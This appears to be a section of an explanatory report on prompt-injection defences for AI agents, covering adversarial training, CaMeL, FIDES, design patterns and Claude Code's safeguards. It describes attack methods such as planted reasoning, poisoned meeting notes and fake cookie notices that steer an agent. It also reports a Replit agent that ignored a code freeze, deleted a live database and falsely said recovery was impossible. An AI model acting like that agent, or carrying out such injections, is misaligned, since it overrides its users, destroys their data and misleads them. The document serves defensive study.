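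*SecPO* (2026) has an attacking model propose several wordings of each injection, uses a judge model to score them, and trains on the most effective ones. This takes 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. Meta-SecAlign needs about half an hour on eight slightly older H100s for a model of the same size. SecPO's developers are releasing the attacks they found so that others can train on them without repeating the search.

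*SecOPD* (2026) gives the model more detailed feedback on its own responses to attacked inputs. In its test on the model Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith, an attack program that learns from its successes, succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% of the time against SecOPD. The AgentDojo results alone would not have shown this gap, because attack success rates there were similar, at 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% for SecOPD.

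OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while they trained to resist it. In each round, the training system picks a task and a place for the attack, such as a search result. GPT-Red tests versions of the attack on the defending model and submits one. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

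OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models. On scenarios from a public challenge in late 2025, it succeeded in more cases than human attackers had. In one attack, GPT-Red wrote a search result in the style of the target model's reasoning, and the target treated the planted reasoning as its own. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, which suggests that training the model to rank instructions had not eliminated the problem in that model.

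OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is its most robust model so far and resists prompt injections well across many evaluations. These are OpenAI's own results, and it had trained the model against its own attacker. Testing with an attacker that was not used in training gives a better idea of how the model will hold up in use.

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) includes a test of this kind on agents that browse a simulated web. The untrained agent completed 74.89% of its tasks without an attack, but only 23.00% when another company's model, Kimi-K3, could plant one injection per task. Three rounds of adversarial training raised completion under attack to 30.72%, recovering only a small part of the loss, and most of that gain came in the first round. These figures count finished tasks, so some failures may be cases where the injection distracted the agent without achieving the attacker's goal.

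*Climbing the Hill* (2026), another independent study, concludes that leading models and defences remain vulnerable to adaptive injection, and that the models are not yet robust enough for secure real-world use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), also independent, reached a similar conclusion, and Chen and colleagues list its search-based attacks among those that still defeat Meta-SecAlign.

People can also adapt their attacks, especially for money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which security researchers attacked AI agents for cash prizes. In one example, a user persuades an assistant over several messages to disclose another patient's medical records. Ranking users above tools does not help here, just as it did not help with the insider who had the firewall logs deleted. The system message has to forbid the disclosure, and the model has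 to keep following that rule.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that training a model on more attacks does not always help more. They ran PISmith and another attack program, RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

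The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that these rates represent 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and that the researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them.

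The result suggests that PISmith's larger collection was worse training material than the smaller one. It does not show that training made the model easier to hijack than no training at all, because both copies had been trained. Even the difference between the collections is uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but outside the first setting the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40.

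The explanation from He and colleagues is plausible. An attack program that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, is likely to reuse it. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by wording, so rephrasing the same trick counts as variety. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

The PIPETTE system breaks successful attacks down into strategies. It then gives the attack program a larger extra reward when known strategies explain a new success less well. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks against any of the three models in that test.

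The study also shows why attack success needs to be read together with usefulness, since an agent that completes few tasks gives attackers less to hijack. One common training method teaches the model to copy recorded good behaviour. On Llama-8B, this cut the highest attack success rate from 47.5% to between 15% and 20%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 40.21% to about 16%.

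Reinforcement learning can produce the same fault if the reward is too simple. He et al. describe a standard reward of 1 when the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up halfway through the user's task gets 0, and so does one that sends the contracts to a stranger, so the agent can't learn from the reward which mistake to correct. PIPETTE adds feedback on individual words. Qwen3-4B trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%.

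### What a low success rate means over many attempts

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 2% each, this gives the earlier figure of 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
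| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time on average because they always work on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Someone who attacks a single task 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. The PIPETTE results also suggest that the formula overestimates the risk. With a success rate of 0.5%, at least one of 250 independent attempts would succeed about 71% of the time, but the persistent attackers succeeded at most 10% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different attacks.

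The error is in the opposite direction when an attacker learns from failures. Wallace and colleagues tested this while building GPT-Red by giving an attacking model the same number of tries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it saw each result and revised its text. The sequence succeeded more often, most clearly when the number of tries was large.

In most of these tests, the attacker can see how the agent responded. A stranger who emails the purchasing agent may see nothing when an attack fails, but he can practise on his own copy of the product or even on a different model. *Climbing the Hill* trained an attacking program on a series of increasingly robust models, because a program that fails every time has nothing to learn from. The trained program also worked on models it had never trained against. The company might therefore receive only the final version of an attack,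 so counting failed attempts in its mailbox would give it little warning.

In OpenAI's experiment with repeated tries, a test case counts as broken if at least one try works, so the published rate already includes the repetition. Using that rate in the formula as a single-attempt rate would count the repetition twice.

A lower rate is still worth having because it forces the attacker to make more attempts. Under the formula, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success at a rate of 1%, and 693 at 0.1%. Someone who sends the same trap to thousands of strangers may move on to easier targets. A lower rate helps less when a well-funded attacker has singled out one company, since a few hundred more automated attempts cost little compared with the value of the company's contracts.

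### Whether training can solve the problem

In 2024, Chen and colleagues took SecAlign's results as a hint that models secure against prompt injection might be possible, while Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Later statements are blunter. The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* says that prompt injection "is not solved", and *GPT-Red* says that robustness "remains far from solved".

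OpenAI hopes that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. That could keep reducing attacks' success rate, and the progress from Meta-SecAlign to SecOPD against the same attack program suggests there is room for improvement. But none of these methods guarantees protection against an attack nobody has tried yet. Everything the developers have reported so far is consistent with David C's doubt that a complete fix will ever exist.

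Better training would also not solve the problem of deciding which text to trust. Chen and colleagues assume that the software can already identify trusted text, and say that their method cannot protect an agent that has to work this out for itself. The purchasing manager's agent would have to do so if she told it to follow the steps in the supplier's form. It would need to follow some of the supplier's instructions to do its job, and only the manager and her company know which ones they would accept.

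## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

Developers can also assume that a model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and build the surrounding software to limit the damage. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a design of this kind from Google DeepMind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its protection is built into the system's design, and the model needs no special training.

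### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. The other reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The first model refers to the second's output only by a label, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the text later.

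This stops a stranger's email from giving orders to the model that can act, but the stranger can still corrupt the values that pass through the system. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore added a way to track those values. A request goes through CaMeL like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language, and never sees what the tools return.
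2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and has to return its answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, called a capability, of where the value came from and who may read it. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their restrictions.
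5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their records. The policy allows the call or refuses it, and the system can ask the user to approve a refused call.

Information-flow control means tracking data through a program and restricting where it may go. Security researchers have studied it since the 1970s.

The split can also help privacy. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that provides the planning model would then see the request but none of the user's documents.

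### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write a program like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("document Bob wants", notes)
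document = get_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

Suppose the document is a launch plan that the user, Bob and Julia may read, and company policy requires every recipient of an email to have permission to read everything in it. If the notes are clean, the reading model returns Bob's real address and the plan's title. The interpreter finds Bob among the plan's permitted readers and sends the email.

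Suppose an outside guest who can edit the notes adds two sentences. One gives a false new address for Bob, and the other tells the assistant to forward the last ten contracts to that address.

The order to forward the contracts fails even if the reading model is completely fooled. The program already exists, none of its lines forwards contracts, and the reading model has no tool for sending anything.

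The false address gets further, because the reading model may well return it. That model's task is to find Bob's address, and the notes now contain the wrong one. Under Willison's original design, the assistant would send the launch plan to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter checks the address against the launch plan's permitted readers, does not find it, and refuses the call or asks the user.

A subtler attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the title, so that the program fetches a salary review. The same policy stops the email if Bob isn't allowed to read salary reviews. If he is allowed, the program sends him the wrong file without breaking any rule.

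### What CaMeL guarantees, and on what assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state CaMeL's guarantee formally. It has two parts:

- **Control-flow integrity** means that the agent's tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of an "if" statement runs, but cannot add a new branch.
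- **Policy enforcement** means that every tool call satisfies the policy.

Both hold no matter how badly the reading model behaves. This protection differs from a low attack success rate because repeated attempts do not improve the chances of an attacker who needs an action that the program does not contain.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and the records are accurate. If the purchasing manager pastes a supplier's text into her own request, the planning model treats it as part of her instructions. The insider who had the firewall logs deleted would also count as a trusted user, so only a policy could have stopped him.

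The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator directed both. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted line, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider.

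The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0.0% with the fix. They ran these tests without policies, so the results concern only control-flow integrity.

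### Completed tasks and added cost

Most tests of CaMeL use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in simulations of an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service.

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with provable security. The revised version, from June 2025, reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

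Two attacks still counted as successful in the paper's evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, which Debenedetti and colleagues consider outside the scope of their defense. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check wrongly counted this as following the review's instructions.

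Other researchers have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that CaMeL completed roughly 29% of tasks under attack.

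The researchers who did these reruns were proposing rival defences, so they had less reason to tune CaMeL carefully. The choice of planning model also matters a great deal, because the model has to write a program for tool outputs it will never see. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and adjust, but CaMeL needs an exact description of each output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

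The same researchers found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests the loss will shrink as models get better at planning, though it did not shrink steadily from one model to the next.

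The extra computation CaMeL needs also varies between studies. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, using GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL. In the small-model tests, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 17,100 for CapLite.

Delays may bother users more than the price of tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured the average time per task under attack, which rose from about 11 seconds to 165 with a Gemini model and from 14 to 105 with a Llama model. Almost three minutes may be fine for a report that runs overnight, but it is a long time to wait for a reply to a supplier.

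AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The argument from CaMeL's design is therefore better evidence of its security than its near-zero rate of successful attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) tested a defence outside the model against an adaptive attacker. The result was consistent with such defences being harder to beat than detection inside the model, but did not establish that they are.

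### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Google DeepMind can supply the interpreter, but the purchasing manager's company has to set the rules about who may receive a contract. If the policy is too strict, the user gets repeated permission prompts, and Willison worries that people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. He also doubts that ordinary users can think through security policies, because he still finds it hard after two decades in the field.

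CaMeL cannot detect false content. If a supplier's email gives the wrong delivery date, CaMeL can record that the date came from the supplier but not whether it is correct. An email can also cause the reading model to return an empty summary, which the agent will then deliver to the right person. A policy could require every input to a tool call to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could not forward summaries of outside mail.

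Some tasks need a plan that depends on what the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response can complete it whatever the data contains. Sending someone a summary of the latest three emails can be data-independent if the agent handles the summary without looking at it. Doing whatever is on today's to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to call. The paper classifies about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data-dependent, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack.

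A planning model can undermine this by writing a very general program. In the reruns from *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the file's text could determine which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies turned off. The program still formally controlled the agent, but it allowed so much that the guarantee gave very little protection.

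Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the travel desk only if a medical file mentions an operation. Even if the email contains nothing from the file, the travel desk can infer from its arrival that the file mentions an operation. Costa and colleagues say that preventing all such leaks would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or their timing.

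### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses information-flow control, but its planning model works one step at a time. The model can read trusted results as they arrive and use them to choose its next action. FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the model's context less trustworthy.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that FIDES derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that combines them:

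{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dina} = {Ben, Carl}

The basic policies follow from these labels. An agent may make a tool call with serious consequences only if both the decision to make it and its inputs came from a trusted context. It may send a message only if every recipient has permission to read the contents. A company can relax the rule about inputs, for instance by allowing untrusted text in a message's body while still requiring a trusted recipient.

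FIDES handles some data-dependent tasks by passing only a very short answer to the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A separate model without tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create an event, and the separate model then fills in the details. An attacker can turn a no into a yes and cause a false calendar entry, but can't fit an instruction to send contracts into that one-word answer.

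Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policies allowed 152 real injections, and FIDES without policies allowed 21. With policies, neither allowed any, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies were meant to permit. The policies therefore provided the security, and the hiding of data mostly helped the agent get more work done under them:

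| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four columns, the ordinary agent averaged 84% without policies and 42% with them, and FIDES averaged 50% (all unweighted). With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

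Labelling untrusted data was easier in the test than it would be in a company. The researchers marked a kind of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to decide which sources an attacker might be able to write to.

### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with the current class of language models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build securely today. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply it:

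| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice within the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
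| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by label | Corrupt the value behind the label |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words once they have become a query | Influence the query, but not the reply that follows |

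The researchers apply these designs to ten example products. For a customer service chatbot that only sends people links to their orders or settings, they suggest the action selector, which needs few resources and no interpreter. For an email and calendar assistant, they suggest planning first, the dual LLM or a full program. For a software engineering agent, they suggest only the dual LLM.

Choosing a pattern requires knowing what the agent is for, so a company that makes one general agent for every customer cannot fully make that choice. A deployer with a narrow task can often get a strong guarantee by giving up flexibility the task doesn't need. The researchers also recommend sandboxes and user confirmation for every agent, whatever its pattern.

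### Agents that use a screen

Agents that click and type on a computer screen are harder to protect with CaMeL. They normally look at the screen after each action to choose the next one, which CaMeL does not allow its planning model to do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes out in advance what to do in every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner appearing or a browser already being open. While the plan runs, a separate model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

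On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This counts a task as complete if any of five plans worked; with a single plan, the design kept 28%. A small open model improved from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks, but this also counts the best of several plans. In real use, someone would have to know which plan had worked, and a failed attempt might already have sent an email or deleted a file.

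This adaptation of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The researchers also adapted FIDES, which completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens because it calls the planning model with the full history at every step.

An attacker can still lead the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included dealing with any cookie notice, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the picture on the screen with the page's underlying code caught only some of these advertisements. Checking with another model did not reliably help either, and slightly altered pixels in an advertisement could fool both models.

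Policies help less with clicks than with email. The input to a "send email" tool includes a recipient, which a policy can check, but the input to a click is only a position on the screen. The same click could close a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is underneath. The guarantee against new actions still holds, but it gives less protection when the planned action is to click on whatever the reading model points to.

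### Checking the plan, or only the action

CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may catch a missing approval only at the last step of a long job. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as that every security incident the agent opens must eventually be closed or passed to a person. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs.

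CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a standard verification tool to look for one that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, are known only when the program runs.

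*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal, treats the planning model as already under the attacker's control rather than trying to keep it away from untrusted text. The model can only propose actions, and a separate process that the model cannot change decides whether to carry them out. Fixed rules handle most decisions, and a language model judges some of the harder ones.

To test this, Fokou skipped the planning model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the checking process. It blocked all of them with its strictest settings and 98.9% with its default settings, which let about three through. This is a sensible test because the result does not depend on how well any model resists injection. But Fokou wrote the test cases himself. A check on single actions also has to distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones, and an email to a new supplier may look the same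 whether the manager or an attacker wanted it sent.

### Use in real products

Google and Microsoft have published research code for CaMeL and FIDES, but there seems to be no public account of either running at scale in a commercial product. The published results come from benchmarks, most of them simulated. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, now works at AI Sequrity and co-authored both the multi-agent and the computer-use studies, so development has continued outside Google.

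*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses obstacles to using the design in companies, including the extra model calls and the work of maintaining policies. It also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go, and recommends a stricter language built for that purpose. A stricter language might strengthen the guarantees, but Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models already write it well, and a planning model that struggled with an unfamiliar language would probably complete fewer tasks.

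## The coding agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Nobody had attacked the agent or hidden instructions for it to find. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions would not have helped, because the instruction it disregarded came from its own user.

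### Nine days on Replit

Replit lets people build an app by describing what they want to an agent, which writes the code, runs it and manages the database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app this way.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its data. According to SaaStr's account of the incident, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the production database, which held the live data. The database contained 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

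Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked at the empty results. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a mistake without any record of why the mistake happened. The deletion itself is much better documented, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it.

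The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work because every version of the database was gone. That was false. Lemkin wrote in a post on X, which LatestLY reproduced, that "the rollback did work". Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said that Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

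SaaStr describes the false claim as a lie and says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. SaaStr also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The agent may simply have invented an answer. Either way, Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could restore. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

### The ignored instruction and the shared database

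The data was lost because the model ignored an instruction and because the deployment let an agent doing development work reach live data. In announcing its fix, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to the aggregator PulseAugur, which carries the announcement. Lemkin had assumed that the two were kept in separate databases.

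The deletion would not have happened if the model had obeyed the freeze. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, so it worked only if the model followed that text every time it acted. As with repeated attacks, even a rare lapse becomes likely over enough actions. And on days without a freeze, even an obedient agent could have deleted the same records by mistake while doing what Lemkin asked.

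Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss even with a disobedient model. The agent would have run the same commands but destroyed only test data. Lemkin would still have had an agent that ignored him, and perhaps a broken program. An obedient model would also have prevented the loss that day, but separation is more reliable because it doesn't require the model to behave well.

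The rollback also mattered, because it recovered the data after both the instruction and the deployment had failed to prevent the deletion.

The risk was application-derived, since the agent could do little damage until the app contained data that somebody needed. But Lemkin had not chosen the shared database. Replit had both built the agent and decided what it could reach, like the phone makers that China's regulators seem to have had in mind. A more careful customer could have kept valuable data out of the app, but according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture gave users no way to enforce a code freeze.

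### What Replit changed

On 20 July, Masad wrote that Replit was starting to separate the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". At launch, each new app had a clean production database, and users had to move changes into it by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can view live data only through a read-only copy. Replit has therefore replaced a deployment risk with a built-in protection. This protection is "inherent" in two of the three senses, because it is part of the system's design and users get it by default.

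The agent can still affect live data in one way, which requires a user's approval. It can delete a column or a table in the development database, and publishing the app applies the same structural change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user to approve, but a user who approves without reading can still lose live data.

The restriction covers the production database that Replit manages. Users can also connect a database from another provider, but Replit's documentation does not promise the same restriction there. When users copied an app under the previous system, the original, the copy and their published versions all shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

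Masad also promised a planning-only mode. Replit's release note *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced it as Plan mode, in which users can ask questions and draw up a to-do list with the agent. The agent does not change the code until the user switches to Build mode. Plan mode would have let Lemkin keep talking to the agent safely during his freeze. But Build mode is the default, so Plan mode protects only people who choose it. SaaStr also doubts that Plan mode amounts to a true freeze.

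Replit responded to the agent's false account of recovery by giving the agent access to Replit's documentation (Replit, *August 1, 2025*, 2025). This should make wrong answers about backups less common but cannot rule them out, so a user who has lost data should still check the recovery tools directly.

### How Claude Code limits what it does

Replit could separate the databases because it hosts the whole app. An agent on a programmer's own computer is harder to confine, because it may be able to use every file, password and network connection that the programmer can. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning access that the agent inherits from its surroundings whether or not the task needs it. Goel, who works at Microsoft, gave a simple agent tasks that needed only tools for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, it used a general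 command line instead. The sample is small, but the result fits the wider argument that agents cause much of their damage with access they didn't need.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of limit on its actions, which Anthropic added at different times.

**Permission prompts** came first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the original design, in which Claude Code can read files but has to ask before it changes one or runs most commands. A few harmless commands, such as displaying a file, need no approval.

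**Sandboxing** followed in October 2025. The programmer sets limits once, and Claude Code works inside them without asking. It can change files in the current project folder but not elsewhere. Its internet traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved sites and asks the programmer about new ones. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any script or program the agent starts. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

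A sandbox restricts where the agent can act, but it doesn't prevent unwise actions within those limits. If the programmer has approved a connection to a live database, the agent can delete records through it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise some of its designs after failures along network routes that the limits permitted. Anthropic still argues for fixed limits rather than relying only on prompts and the model's own safeguards. When the sandbox launched, it protected only users who switched it on.

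**Automatic screening**, which Anthropic calls auto mode, has another model judge the agent's actions in place of the programmer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and undo later.
2. For everything else, a screening model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
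3. If the quick check blocks an action, the same model looks again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to turn to the user.

The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the screening model into a bad decision. It removed the tool results mainly because an attacker might have planted instructions in them, as in EchoLeak.

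Anthropic designed the screening mostly for accidents. Its internal log records one agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager, meaning they try to help but go beyond what the user authorised. Lemkin's agent was probably overeager too, although nobody has published enough of its working to be sure.

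On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, but remained optional for large organisations.

### Whether people catch dangerous commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. It takes these high rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

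A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that programmers approve commands out of habit. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a fully attentive programmer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. To tell whether programmers are paying attention, a test would have to include a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by giving coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

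| Response to the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

By a rough estimate from these figures, adding people as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. It would also have brought back all the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

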